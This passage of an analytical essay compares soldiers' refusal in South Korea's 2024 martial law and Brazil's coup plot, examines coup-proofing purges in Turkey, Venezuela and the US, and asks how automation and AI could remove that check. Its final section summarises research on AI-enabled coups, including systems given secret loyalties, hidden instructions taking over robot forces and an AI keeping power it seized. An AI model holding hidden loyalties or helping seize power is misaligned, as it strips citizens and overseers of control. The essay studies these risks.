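|---|---|---|---|
| **Timing** | Most troops learned of the plan that night | Commanders saw drafts before any order | Strong in both |
| **Forces needed** | A few hundred soldiers at one building | The army, across the country | Strong for Brazil; partly inferred for South Korea |
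| **Legislative action** | Vote within three hours | None on the drafts | Strong for South Korea |
| **Public resistance** | About 2,000 people at the Assembly; some helped legislators get in | The visible crowds wanted intervention | Strong for South Korea; absent in Brazil |
| **Foreign signals** | The attempt surprised the United States | US officials had urged respect for the election since 2021 | Inferred for Brazil; unlikely for South Korea |
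| **Fear of punishment** | Courts had convicted two former military rulers in 1996 | An amnesty had protected the dictatorship's officers | Inferred in both |

The number of units each plan needed helps explain why refusal worked so differently in the two countries. Yoon had to keep about 40 of the 190 legislators out of one room for one vote. Kwak's reluctance alone could not guarantee the outcome, since Lee Jin-woo's troops or the police might have kept them out, but a half-hour delay by anyone involved could have changed it. Bolsonaro had to stop an inauguration and then govern a country of more than 200 million people. A colonel's delay would have made little difference to that, and Garnier's marines could not have done it alone. Baptista told the police that the coup would possibly have gone ahead if Freire Gomes had agreed. That is one participant's opinion, but it is consistent with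 Bolsonaro never signing the decree.

Public resistance had a visible effect in Seoul, where people helped legislators over the fences and stood in the way of soldiers. Brazil is a counterexample to the idea that officers refuse mainly because they fear having to shoot at crowds, because the crowd outside Freire Gomes's headquarters was begging him to act. Lula's voters would probably have filled the streets if he had, but whether the general expected that is a guess.

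Fear of prison explains little. South Korea had convicted the former military rulers Chun Doo-hwan and Roh Tae-woo for their part in an earlier seizure of power, although a president soon pardoned them. Brazil had never imprisoned anyone for the coup of 1964. If punishment were the main deterrent, South Korea's generals should have been more reluctant than Brazil's, yet its senior commanders sent their troops, while two of Brazil's three service chiefs refused. Both countries now have a recent example of long sentences, which may weigh more heavily on future commanders.

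The evidence that foreign pressure mattered is weaker. American officials, including the director of the CIA and the defence secretary, had spent more than a year telling Brazilian counterparts to respect the election. Commanders may have inferred that they would lose American training and equipment after a coup, but neither of the two who refused to support one gave this as the main reason. In South Korea, the National Assembly had voted to lift martial law before foreign governments could do much.

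Yoon also had more time left in office than Bolsonaro after meeting resistance. Freire Gomes refused to help Bolsonaro in December 2022, with only weeks left in the presidential term. Yoon told his defence minister, Shin Won-sik, about his interest in martial law in March 2024, and Shin objected. That September, Yoon moved Shin to another post and replaced him with Kim Yong-hyun, though nobody has proved that Shin's objection was the reason.

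## How governments remove officers and test their loyalty

Whatever President Yoon's reason for replacing Shin as defence minister, the change probably spared him a refusal on the night he declared martial law. Political scientists call such precautions coup-proofing, meaning measures that make the armed forces less likely to act against a ruler. Most research on coup-proofing concerns dictators who fear a coup, but the same measures also make soldiers less likely to refuse an elected leader's orders. Many of them are legal in a democracy, and some are part of civilian control, since a president needs the power to dismiss generals in order to control them.

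### The tools

Dismissal is the fastest tool. It lets the leader fill the post with someone he has chosen, and it also affects how other officers behave. If he dismisses a general for disobeying a particular order, other officers learn to obey similar orders. When a dismissal goes unexplained, cautious officers will avoid everything that might have been the reason.

Forced retirement changes who commands just as effectively but attracts less attention, because the officer keeps his pension and usually leaves with a ceremony. It hurts the officer less than disgrace would, but it also carries less political risk for the leader, so officers may expect the leader to use it more readily.

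Blocking promotions works slowly and affects officers much further down the ranks. An army normally promotes its generals from among its own colonels, so a leader who strikes a few names off the promotion list each year can reshape the high command within a decade. Meanwhile, colonels and majors who hope to become generals will try to work out why those officers were rejected.

Prosecution can remove hundreds of officers and publicly discredit them if prosecutors and judges cooperate. Officers also learn from it that retirement will not protect them.

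A loyalty test is any check that makes an officer's career depend on allegiance to a leader or party. Asking officers what they believe reveals little because they all know which answer is expected, so ideological screening tends to rely on what they have written, whom they have worked for and whether they have raised objections.

Rewards can also keep officers loyal. Promotions, houses and import licences give a commander more to gain if the leader stays in power. Corrupt rewards are especially effective because the next government could prosecute him for accepting them.

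Surveillance makes refusal harder to coordinate, because any colleague a commander asks about refusing may be an informer. If army units do refuse, the leader can send a rival force, such as a presidential guard or a party militia, in their place or use it to threaten them. James Quinlivan's 1999 study of coup-proofing in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia found that all three governments kept parallel forces and several security agencies that watched the army and one another.

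Even an inaccurate loyalty test can change an army considerably. Suppose that 30 of 100 colonels would refuse an order to close parliament. The government can't tell which ones, so it removes everyone who has openly disagreed with a superior. This removes 18 of the 30 refusers and 14 of the other 70 colonels. Of the 68 who remain, 12 would refuse, which lowers the share from 30 per cent to about 18. If carrying out the order takes five of these colonels, picked at random, the chance that at least one would refuse falls from 84 per cent to 63. The government has also lost 14 colonels who would have obeyed, and the 12 remaining refusers have learned to keep quiet.

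### Loyalty and competence

A ruler may deliberately give up competent officers for more loyal ones. The economists Georgy Egorov and Konstantin Sonin modelled a dictator's choice of minister in *Dictators and Their Viziers* (2011). A competent minister is better at judging how strong the dictator's enemies are, so he knows when he would gain from betrayal. An incompetent minister is more likely to stay loyal because he cannot tell. An insecure dictator therefore has a reason to choose the incompetent minister even though he will do the job worse. The same logic applies to a commander estimating whether a self-coup will succeed, since a shrewd commander will abandon a failing president sooner.

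In *The Dictator's Army* (2015), Caitlin Talmadge compared the armies of North and South Vietnam, and those of Iran and Iraq. She found that armies fought badly when their rulers promoted officers for loyalty, restricted training and kept commanders from communicating with one another. Iraqi units improved late in the war with Iran, after Saddam Hussein relaxed some of these restrictions.

Adam Scharpf and Christian Gläßel (2020) studied 4,287 Argentine officers who served around the time of the last dictatorship. Officers with poor records, whose careers were likely to end early, were more likely to join the secret police, where they could earn advancement. A leader who needs people for repressive work may find volunteers among officers whom a merit system has passed over.

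Erica De Bruin's *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020) finds that rival forces make coups more likely to fail, but that creating a new force raises the risk of a coup attempt in the following year, presumably because army officers resent the competition.

These studies mostly concern dictators who fear a coup or have to fight a war. Closing a legislature takes little tactical skill, so a president planning a self-coup may worry less than Saddam did about losing competent generals.

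### Turkey

Turkey's army had a long record of removing elected governments, so Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's government had good reason to want generals out of politics. From 2007 prosecutors pursued an alleged secret network called Ergenekon, which they said was plotting to overthrow him. In August 2013 a court convicted most of the 275 defendants and sentenced İlker Başbuğ, a retired chief of the general staff, to life in prison. In the Sledgehammer case, which concerned an alleged 2003 coup plan, a court convicted more than 300 of 365 defendants in September 2012. Nearly all the defendants were serving or retired officers.

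Much of the Sledgehammer evidence was forged. Files supposedly saved in 2003 contained traces of Microsoft Office 2007. The economist Dani Rodrik, whose father-in-law was the lead defendant, helped document the errors. A retrial acquitted 236 people in March 2015, and in 2019 a court found no proof that the Ergenekon network had existed. By then the trials had changed the military's leadership. In July 2011 the chief of the general staff and the heads of the army, navy and air force quit together over the arrests, and the government quickly filled their posts.

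Many observers think that followers of the cleric Fethullah Gülen in the police and judiciary drove both cases. Gülen was then Erdoğan's ally, and officers sympathetic to him advanced as others went to prison. The government blames the same movement for the coup attempt of 15 July 2016, in which about 250 people died, not counting the plotters. Gülen denied ordering the coup. If the government is right, the earlier trials helped promote some of the officers who later tried to overthrow it.

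The second purge was much faster. Within two weeks the government had used an emergency decree to discharge 149 generals and admirals, about 40 per cent of the total. It has since removed more than 20,000 military personnel. Trying people who had bombed parliament was easy to justify, but investigators also relied on indirect signs of Gülenist ties, such as use of a messaging app and patterns of calls from payphones. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights found that Turkey had violated the rights of a teacher convicted largely for using the app.

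The army could still fight. It sent troops into Syria six weeks after the coup attempt, but the air force was so short of pilots that it tried to bring back those who had left. No coup attempt has followed. In August 2024 a group of newly graduated lieutenants raised their swords and chanted that they were the soldiers of Mustafa Kemal, the founder of the secular republic. The military expelled five of them and three of their superiors in January 2025. A lieutenant can therefore expect at least as harsh a punishment for questioning an order.

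### Venezuela

Venezuela's purge began after officers refused an order from President Hugo Chávez and then overthrew him. On 11 April 2002, Chávez ordered troops to deploy as a huge opposition march approached his palace, and senior officers refused. People died in shooting near the palace. Commanders then forced Chávez out and installed a business leader, Pedro Carmona, who dissolved the legislature and the Supreme Court. Loyal soldiers, including paratroopers under General Raúl Baduel, helped restore Chávez within two days.

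That August the Supreme Court declined to put four senior officers on trial, so Chávez relied mainly on retirements, transfers and promotions. In October 2002 fourteen officers occupied a square in Caracas and called for disobedience, and more than a hundred eventually joined them. Their protest in uniform made it easier for the government to identify officers it could not trust.

Chávez and his successor, Nicolás Maduro, used almost every available tool to keep the military loyal. From 2007 soldiers had to salute with the slogan "Fatherland, socialism or death". A militia answered to the president, and officers ran ministries and state companies. In 2016 Maduro put his defence minister in charge of the food supply. By 2019, according to the American admiral responsible for the region, Venezuela had about 2,000 generals. Reuters reported the same year that agreements signed in 2008 had let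 Cuba train Venezuelan agents and reorganize military intelligence to watch the country's own soldiers. Even Baduel went to prison on corruption charges after he opposed Chávez's plan to change the constitution in 2007, and he died in custody in 2021.

These measures seem to have worked. When the opposition leader Juan Guaidó called for a military uprising in April 2019, few senior officers joined him. After the election of July 2024, the authorities declared Maduro the winner without publishing the detailed results, and the defence minister pledged loyalty to him. The army did not stop American forces from capturing Maduro, as the Los Angeles Times' *Hegseth confirms that the U.S. military will cut 20% of its generals and admirals* (2026) notes, but few armies could have. The government used so many tools together that nobody can say which mattered most, though rewards probably mattered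 a lot, since many generals stood to lose their income as well as their posts.

### Poland and Hungary

Poland's Law and Justice party won power in 2015, and its defence minister, Antoni Macierewicz, wanted younger commanders with fewer links to the communist era. By early 2017 his ministry said it had replaced 90 per cent of the leaders in the General Staff and 82 per cent of those in the General Command, which runs the forces in peacetime. Many officers, including the chief of the General Staff, resigned rather than wait to be dismissed. Macierewicz also created a Territorial Defence Force, which initially reported to him instead of to the General Staff. Opponents called it a party army, but it has mostly done border duty and disaster relief.

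Other institutions limited Macierewicz. In August 2017 President Andrzej Duda, from the same political camp, held up the minister's list of new generals, and Macierewicz lost his post the following January. Law and Justice lost its majority in October 2023 and left office that December. Nobody is known to have asked the army to keep the party in power, so the peaceful handover does not show how the new commanders would have responded to such a request. But it does show that even a very large turnover of generals need not end in a self-coup.

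In January 2023 Hungary's government used an emergency decree to let the defence minister retire soldiers aged 45 or over who had served for at least 25 years, with two months' notice. The government said it wanted a younger army, but critics suspected it of removing officers with strong NATO ties. About 170 were removed, according to press reports. In April the government also dismissed the chief of staff, Romulusz Ruszin-Szendi, who later joined the opposition. Because the decree permitted retirements without requiring them, the minister could choose whom to keep under a seemingly neutral age rule.

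### American removals since January 2025

Pete Hegseth's first target was a retired officer, General Mark Milley. In late January 2025, Hegseth removed Milley's security detail, suspended his clearance and ordered an investigation of his conduct as chairman of the Joint Chiefs (Shane, 2025, *Hegseth strips Milley of security detail, orders investigation*). President Joe Biden had pardoned Milley a few days earlier, so administrative penalties were the main option left. Republican lawmakers wanted to punish Milley for undermining civilian control (Shane, 2025, *Senators demand new investigation into former Gen. Milley's conduct*). His calls to China, which he says were authorized, are a fair subject for an inquiry, but an inquiry did not require removing his security detail.

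The removals of serving officers began in February. Cook (2026), in *Hegseth fires top military planner*, and Scribner (2026), in *All of the top military leaders who have exited under Hegseth*, list the main ones, including these:

| Date | Officer | Official reason | Reported reason or context |
|---|---|---|---|
| **February 2025** | General CQ Brown, chairman of the Joint Chiefs | "Not the right man for the moment" | Hegseth had suggested firing him over diversity policies |
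| **February 2025** | Admiral Lisa Franchetti, head of the Navy | None | Hegseth had called her a "DEI hire", a reference to diversity programmes |
| **February 2025** | Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer, the top Army and Air Force lawyers | No individual cause | Hegseth had called military lawyers "roadblocks" |
| **April 2025** | Vice Admiral Shoshana Chatfield, representative to a NATO committee | "Loss of confidence in her ability to lead" | Past support for diversity |
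| **October 2025** | Admiral Alvin Holsey, head of Southern Command | Retirement | Weeks after his command began striking suspected drug boats |
| **October 2025** | Lieutenant General Joseph McGee, the Joint Staff's chief planner | Retirement | Disputes with Hegseth and General Caine |
| **April 2026** | General Randy George, head of the Army | None | Several competing accounts |
| **October 2026** | Lieutenant General Brett Sylvia, McGee's successor | Leaking classified information | An anonymous source cited lack of confidence |

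By the autumn of 2026 Trump and Hegseth had removed or pushed out more than two dozen senior officers. That is about 3 per cent of American generals and admirals, far below the Turkish share in 2016, but the removals were concentrated at the top. Brown, Franchetti, George and David Allvin, the head of the Air Force, all left the Joint Chiefs before their terms ended.

Removing the lawyers may affect refusal more than removing the chiefs, because a commander who doubts an order will ask a lawyer. Federal law bars Defense Department officials from interfering with the independent advice of these senior lawyers, but it does not stop the government from replacing them. Their successors know that Hegseth regards inconvenient legal advice as obstruction.

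George's removal has at least three reported explanations. Defence24's *Trump appoints new US Army Chief of Staff* relays two: Hegseth feared losing his own job to Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, an ally of George, and George had been an aide to Biden's defence secretary. The third concerns two Army Apache helicopters that flew low over the home of Kid Rock, a musician who supports Trump, on 28 March. The Army grounded the pilots and began an inquiry. Mint's *Was Kid Rock helicopter probe behind US Army chief Randy George's ouster?* relays a Washington Post report that General Christopher LaNeve, George's deputy, told George that Hegseth did not want the inquiry to continue. George reportedly thought the Army should follow its usual procedure. He lost his post on 2 April, five days after the flight, and LaNeve became acting chief. The timing is suspicious but does not prove a connection, and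 the sources are anonymous.

Sylvia's case is different because the Pentagon gave a specific reason. *Senior US general fired, accused of leaking classified information* (Stewart, 2026) reported the accusation the day after he lost his post. He failed three polygraph tests, according to a Pentagon official quoted by CBS News and cited in *Joint Chiefs' top military planner latest general to be ousted from job* (Slayton and Nieberg, 2026). In November the acting Army secretary was considering whether to discipline him. The Daily Beast's *Pentagon Pete's Secret Plot Against Top General Exposed* reports that people familiar with the case told The Washington Post that Sylvia may have kept his remarks general enough to avoid disclosing secrets, as senior officers routinely do with reporters. Dismissing a general who leaks war plans would be ordinary accountability. But the government had not charged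 Sylvia, and a polygraph is poor evidence, so it is too early to say whether he leaked them.

### Blocked promotions

Hegseth's dispute over Colonel Dave Butler shows how delaying promotions can push an officer out without dismissing him. Butler, a former spokesman for Milley, was on a list of about three dozen Army officers due for promotion. Hegseth objected to several of them but reportedly could not legally strike names from the list, and he held up everyone on it for nearly four months. Driscoll resisted pressure to fire Butler. In February 2026 Butler chose to retire so that the others could advance (Newsmax's *Hegseth Orders Removal of Army Adviser Linked to Milley* (2026)).

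In March, Hegseth blocked four Army colonels, two Black men and two women, from becoming brigadier generals. Driscoll and other Army leaders had refused to remove their names. One colonel had written a paper about why Black officers chose support jobs over combat ones, and another had served during the withdrawal from Afghanistan, according to a New York Times account cited in *Hegseth reportedly removes 2 Black, 2 female Army officers from 1-star promotion list* (Military Times, 2026). An unnamed official told NPR that Hegseth was weeding out senior officers considered "ideologically incompatible" (*Defense Secretary Hegseth intervened to stop promotions of Black and female officers*, 2026). The Pentagon called that report "fake news" and said it promotes on merit alone.

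In May, Hegseth blocked the promotions of nine Navy officers whom a board of admirals had chosen, including three women and two Black men. ABC News' *Hegseth blocks promotion of several Navy officers to 1-star rank* (2026) reports that he also tried to promote one of his own aides, a captain who had not held the kind of command the board required. *Pete Hegseth Blocks Six Army Officers From Two-Star General Promotions* (Scott, 2026) reports that he later removed at least six officers from the Army's list for two-star general. The Hill's *Hegseth blocks promotions of 4 Army officers with ties to sacked generals* (2026) describes another group of officers he blocked, some of whom had links to generals he had ousted.

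Hegseth's authority to do this is disputed. ABC News says a defense secretary can intervene for cause. TAG24's *Hegseth blocks promotion of female and Black Navy officers in latest diversity crackdown* cites Pentagon rules that require the cause to be a moral, mental or physical failing. Writing a paper is not clearly such a failing. Senator Jack Reed said removing the four Army officers would be illegal if the reports were accurate.

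### Reported reasons that bear on refusal

Most of the reported reasons concern diversity programmes, personal rivalries or leaks, which have little direct bearing on whether an officer would refuse to help a self-coup. Two are more relevant, though the Pentagon has confirmed neither. El Cronista cites national media reports that some officers lost their posts after disagreeing with Hegseth, including over the use of troops on American streets. It also cites officials who told The Atlantic that officers had lost their jobs because they were seen as close to Milley.

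If the report about street deployments is right, the government has removed people for giving the kind of advice that even strict defenders of obedience want from officers. But El Cronista names nobody who lost a post for that reason, so the claim is hard to check. The connection to Milley has better support, because Butler is a named example and Hegseth's actions against Milley are public. Having worked for Milley is little evidence of an officer's competence, but it may be some evidence of whether he would resist Trump, since Trump's supporters see Milley as the general who did.

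Removals can also discourage objections in ways the government never intended. An officer who reads that the government removed George over a helicopter inquiry may become more careful about disciplining Trump's supporters, even if the story is wrong.

### The case for the changes

Presidents are entitled to choose their commanders. By law, the president can remove the chairman and the service chiefs before their terms end, and Schake regards that kind of power as healthy. Barack Obama's administration replaced two commanders in Afghanistan in little over a year. A president who promises voters a different military also needs senior officers who will carry out the changes.

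Hegseth says that earlier administrations had their own ideological preferences and promoted officers because of their race or gender. If that were true of a particular officer, reversing the decision would restore merit. But he has not published evidence about any of the officers whose promotions he blocked, and boards of senior officers had chosen them.

His argument about numbers is better. He told senators in January 2025 that the country had won the Second World War with seven four-star generals and now had 44. In May 2025 he ordered a 20 per cent cut in four-star posts and a 10 per cent cut in general and admiral posts overall. On 30 September 2026 he doubled the overall cut to 20 per cent, to take effect by 1 January, and called it "accountability and long overdue". The larger cut would remove about 170 officers and leave around 680, according to Federal News Network's *Pentagon to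 cut 20% of general and admiral positions by Jan. 1* (2026). Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, said there might be "some validity" to reducing a top-heavy force, but wanted to see the reasoning first.

Congress fixes the number of general and admiral posts by law, but the government can leave them empty by not nominating anyone (Los Angeles Times, *Hegseth is set to announce more cuts to the military's general and admiral ranks*, 2026). Hegseth can therefore make the cut without a vote. Driscoll reportedly warned Trump that the removals were already leaving the Army with too few experienced candidates for senior commands (Attack of the Fanboy, *Why is Pete Hegseth cutting 20% of general and admiral positions?*).

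Defenders can also point to General George Marshall, who became Army chief of staff in 1939 and forced out hundreds of officers before the United States entered World War II. Frankel, in *Uniformed Conformity*, rejects the comparison because Marshall wanted officers suited to a coming war, not ones loyal to himself or President Franklin Roosevelt. He is probably right, but his argument depends on knowing both men's motives, which are harder to compare than their actions.

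### Accountability or loyalty selection

Four observable tests can help distinguish a government that holds officers accountable from one that selects them for loyalty. The first kind should be able to state a cause for each removal and should accept review by people it does not control. The successors should have records at least as good as their predecessors', and officers who object through proper channels should keep their careers. A government selecting for loyalty will tend to fail all four tests, although secrecy or poor management could explain a single failure.

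| Test | Marshall, 1940–41 | Turkey after July 2016 | United States since 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Stated cause** | Age and fitness for wartime command | Alleged links to the coup or Gülen, often without individual explanation | Seldom given; Sylvia is the clearest exception |
| **Outside review** | Congress passed a law, and retired officers reviewed records | None before the decrees; a commission heard appeals later | The Senate votes on successors, not removals |
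| **Successors** | Unusually able, including Dwight Eisenhower | Many capable, but severe gaps among pilots | Mostly experienced, some close to Hegseth |
| **Dissent** | Marshall complained when his staff agreed with everything | Very little tolerance | Several objectors have lost posts; causes disputed |

The United States does worst at explaining why it removes officers. Vice Admiral Nancy Lacore lost command of the Navy Reserve in 2025. The Daily Beast reported in *Hegseth Brutally Taken Down by Navy Chief He Fired* that the Pentagon still gave no reason when The Washington Post asked for one, after she had won a seat in Congress. Privacy can justify withholding details of misconduct, but it is a weak excuse for telling neither the public nor the officer what she did wrong.

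The evidence on successors is mixed. Dan Caine was a retired three-star general who had held none of the posts that the law normally requires of a chairman, so Trump had to waive the requirement. LaNeve has commanded the 82nd Airborne Division and the Eighth Army, and ExecutiveGov's *Gen. Christopher LaNeve Nominated as Army Chief of Staff* describes a similarly strong career for Marcus Evans, who was nominated as LaNeve's deputy. Neither looks like the incompetent loyalist of Egorov and Sonin's model. But LaNeve had also been Hegseth's senior military assistant, and Hegseth praised him as "exactly what President Trump expects". A government with hundreds of generals can often find one who is both competent and loyal, so good qualifications do not rule out a loyalty test.

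Congress has reviewed very little. LaNeve was acting Army chief for more than seven months before Trump nominated him in November 2026, and senators of both parties had objected to him, according to Yeni Şafak's *Trump nominates acting Army chief LaNeve for permanent post*. Leaving an acting chief in place lets a president avoid a confirmation vote he might lose. In *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight of the Department of Defense*, Cassidy and Swick (2026) argue that Congress still has tools in its annual defence bill, but Senate Democrats have blocked the latest bill over the Iran war. The vote to begin debate failed 50 to 46 in July, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*.

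The House voted 211 to 204 in November to sidetrack articles of impeachment against Hegseth (Defense Daily's *Trump Officially Nominates LaNeve To Be Army Chief*). The eleven Democrats who missed the vote could have changed the result if they had attended and the absent Republicans had not. Even if the House had impeached him, removing him would have required a two-thirds vote in the Senate.

The treatment of dissent matters most for refusal and is the hardest to judge, because officers who have learned not to object leave no record. Driscoll refused to strike the four colonels' names, lost that dispute and resigned in August after months of friction with Hegseth. He was a civilian with his own standing in the administration, so a colonel could reasonably expect to be treated worse. Butler gave up his career although nobody had publicly accused him of anything. However, Driscoll kept his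 post for five months after his refusal became public, and no officer is known to have faced trial for giving unwelcome advice.

The 20 per cent cut will provide better evidence because it is large enough to show a pattern. If Hegseth abolishes posts because two headquarters have merged, the officers who lose them should include his favourites as well as his critics. If former aides to Milley and George lose their posts in disproportionate numbers, or if the government later refills the posts, streamlining will be a much less convincing explanation. Democrats will control the Senate from January, and if LaNeve's nomination is still pending, senators can ask him under oath what he told George about the helicopters.

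## What automation would do to the safeguard

A government that purges officers still needs other people to carry out its orders, but automation could reduce how many it needs. If software can plan an operation and machines can patrol a street or use force, a leader has to persuade fewer people, and those who remain may know less about what they are helping to do.

### The same order with fewer people

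In the earlier example, a president tells his defence minister at nine in the evening to keep members of parliament out of their building. A senior commander then has to work out the units, routes, timings and rules for using force, and this work gives him his best opportunity to ask what the order means. If the army had planning software, surveillance drones and armed ground robots, the software would produce that plan within a minute of the minister passing on the instruction. The commander would receive it finished, with a request to approve it.

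With automation, drones watch the streets, cameras compare faces with a list of people allowed inside, and robots block the doors. The president may need only the minister, the commander, an operations officer and a technician, instead of soldiers at every entrance.

Automation would give military personnel less time to think. In Seoul in 2024, special forces waited 43 minutes for permission to fly through restricted airspace because officers wanted to know the purpose of the flights. An automated system could approve the same request in seconds if the request carried the right code.

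Remote operators would also see less than soldiers on the scene. The soldiers inside South Korea's National Assembly could see the staff blocking their way, but an operator several miles away might see only a marker labelled "unauthorized person". *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a US strategy for linking the services' sensors and weapons in three steps, "sense", "make sense" and "act". AI is central to the second step, where it organizes and analyses incoming information for the commander. An officer who depends on software for that step will find it harder to notice when an operation's stated purpose is false.

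Automation shifts control of an operation towards whoever sets the system's instructions. Somebody has to decide who counts as authorized, which commands the robots accept and who may change those settings. A general has to persuade or threaten a thousand soldiers to change what they will do, but an administrator, or an intruder with the administrator's password, might change what a thousand robots do with one update.

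### Why some researchers expect easier self-coups

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their citizens partly because they depend on them for taxes, work and soldiers. According to the paper, security forces restrain a government in two ways. A government that badly mistreats its forces, or the part of the population they come from, risks a coup or an uprising that the forces do nothing to stop. Soldiers and police can also refuse particular orders, individually or as organizations. Automation would weaken both restraints, and better surveillance could let a government break up protests before they grew.

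Automation could remove this safeguard without anyone planning a self-coup. Kulveit and colleagues expect governments to automate because rival states are doing so and because machines are cheaper and quicker than officials. They also expect governments to like systems that do not "challenge authority based on personal convictions". A defence ministry might see this as reliability, but it would also mean that the systems could not be counted on to refuse an order. The evidence for the broader argument is suggestive at best. Their main historical comparison is with states that live on oil revenue, which show what happens when a government depends less on taxpayers. Those states still need soldiers and spend some of the money on keeping them loyal, so the comparison doesn't show what happens when a government needs fewer troops.

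*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, describes a faster way automation could weaken this safeguard. Even dictators now rely on supporters who can abandon them, but a dictator with an army of drones and robots built to obey him would need far fewer. Leaders already in power could use such a force for a self-coup. Foreign enemies or company insiders could also take it over through cyberattacks or hidden instructions, and a leading company might build its own. MacAskill and Moorhouse base this on a forecast that AI will compress about a century of technological progress into a decade. If progress is much slower, legislatures and courts will have more time to respond.

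In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine how a small group could seize power with AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as weapons development and planning. They argue that the risk is higher if leaders can make an AI workforce loyal to themselves alone, if someone can give a system a secret loyalty that is hard to detect, or if a few people have exclusive access to the most useful capabilities. In Forethought's summary of the report, *AI-enabled coups*, they name heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects as the people most likely to attempt a coup, and say one could happen even in established democracies.

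An elected leader might not need robots to consolidate power. *How AI-enabled coups could allow a tiny group to seize power* (Wiblin, 2025), an interview with Davidson, distinguishes a military coup from a gradual process in which elected leaders use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The gradual process resembles democratic backsliding, which soldiers' refusal never did much to prevent.

If a system's loyalties are open, a legislature can ask whom it obeys and refuse to fund it. Secret loyalties are harder to counter because the system's operators may believe that it follows the law. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) raises a related worry that a company could build up power unnoticed, and eventually disrupt democratic institutions, by using its most advanced systems internally before outsiders know what those systems can do.

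A commenter on the LessWrong version of *AI-enabled coups* points out that the plotters would have to trust the AI to seize power for them, and could not easily use humans to control it at the same time. An AI with aims of its own might then keep the power it had seized. This risk gives a cautious president a reason to hesitate, but it is less reassuring to everyone else, because parliament would be closed whether the president or the AI ended up in power.

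### Headcount and independence

Suppose an order succeeds only if n people all cooperate, and each independently refuses with probability 0.05. The order then succeeds with probability 0.95^n, which is about 13 per cent with 40 people and about 81 per cent with 4. The first row of the table gives these results, and each of the other rows changes one assumption.

| Assumption | 40 people needed | 4 people needed |
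|---|---|---|
| **Each decides independently** | 13% | 81% |
| **Half the time, all decide alike** | 54% | 88% |
| **All always decide alike** | 95% | 95% |
| **Independent, but the leader can replace each refuser once** | 90% | 99% |

If everyone always decides alike, cutting the number of people from 40 to 4 does not change the chance of a refusal, because the group effectively makes one decision. Real armies probably fall somewhere between independent and identical decisions, since commanders watch one another before choosing. Copies of one AI model that receive the same instruction may all respond the same way, so a thousand robots running that model might provide no more independent judgement than one.

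The last row shows that even a human army can be a weak safeguard. If a leader can replace each refuser with someone equally likely to refuse, an order that needs 40 people succeeds about nine times in ten. Replacing people takes time, though, so refusal is more useful against a leader who has only one night.

Suppose that copies of one model replace 36 of the 40 people, and that the model refuses the order with probability r. The order then goes through with probability (1 − r) × 0.95^4. That is 77 per cent if r is 0.05 and 81 per cent if the model never refuses, but 8 per cent if r is 0.9, which is lower than with 40 independent people. An automated army could therefore protect parliament better than a human one, but only while r stays high, and whoever trains or configures the model can change r for every copy at once.

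Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Whether this helps depends on how the government uses the systems. Suppose each of four suppliers' systems has an even chance of refusing. If an operation needs all four, it succeeds about 6 per cent of the time. If it needs only one, it succeeds about 94 per cent of the time, because the president can try each system until one complies. A purchasing rule would therefore have to give the suppliers separate, necessary jobs, for example by having one company's system plan an operation and another's check it.

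### What US forces use now

Most of the military AI described in public still advises or assists people. Defence contractors sell command software that automatically assigns tasks to drones and proposes the steps of an attack, according to Fujimoto and Benz. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* relays an Al Jazeera report that US forces used Claude, Anthropic's family of AI models, in the January 2026 operation that captured Nicolás Maduro. The US military has also announced an autonomous warfare command, which is better evidence of its ambitions than of what its machines can do without people. The deployments to American cities in 2025 and 2026 relied on thousands of human troops.

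Software can influence human judgement long before it replaces soldiers. On 28 February 2026 a US strike hit a primary school in Minab, Iran, and killed more than 150 people, mostly children. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Claude Marked an Iranian School as a Military Target* relays a Bloomberg report that flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI all played a role. Some staff reportedly relied too heavily on Maven, Palantir's targeting system. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault. If the report is right, people who could have objected to the strike did not check the target closely enough to find a reason to object.

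The AI-enabled coups that Davidson and his co-authors describe would need much more capable systems than these, and probably more trustworthy ones. An Anthropic spokesman said in November 2026 that today's most advanced models were "not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". The company has an interest in saying so, because it is in a legal dispute over that use. But Fujimoto and Benz also find that there is no generally accepted way to verify how such a system will behave. Inspectors enforcing a nuclear treaty could tell two outwardly identical missiles apart by measuring neutrons, but no equivalent test exists for AI.

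Partial automation could still weaken the safeguard sooner. Planning software might replace the staff officers who would have asked about an operation's purpose. Software that reads officers' messages might also help a government judge their loyalty more accurately, so that the government removed more of the likely refusers and fewer of the officers who would have obeyed.

### Where refusal could move

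The operators would be closest to the action, and there would be few of them. A president could choose them individually, which is impossible with a whole brigade.

There would be more maintainers, since robots need charging, repairs, ammunition and working communications. The French conscripts who sabotaged vehicles in Algeria in 1961 showed how much people in supporting jobs can obstruct a coup. This is a good reason to doubt that a ruler could soon govern a country with machines alone. Maintainers offer less protection against a self-coup, which might be over before the robots need any maintenance.

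Engineers could refuse to write or install an update. A civilian engineer can normally quit without facing a court-martial, so refusing is safer for her than for a captain. But she may not know what the update is for, and her employer can give the work to a colleague. An engineer who is secretly loyal to the president could also do more harm than a disloyal sergeant.

A supplier can refuse much earlier, by limiting in a contract what the customer may do with its product. Anthropic tried this with the Pentagon.

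### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in 2024, according to a court order reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). In September 2025, the Pentagon insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* summarizes a petition in which Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation*, the Pentagon held that a private vendor should not decide how the military uses technology it has bought.

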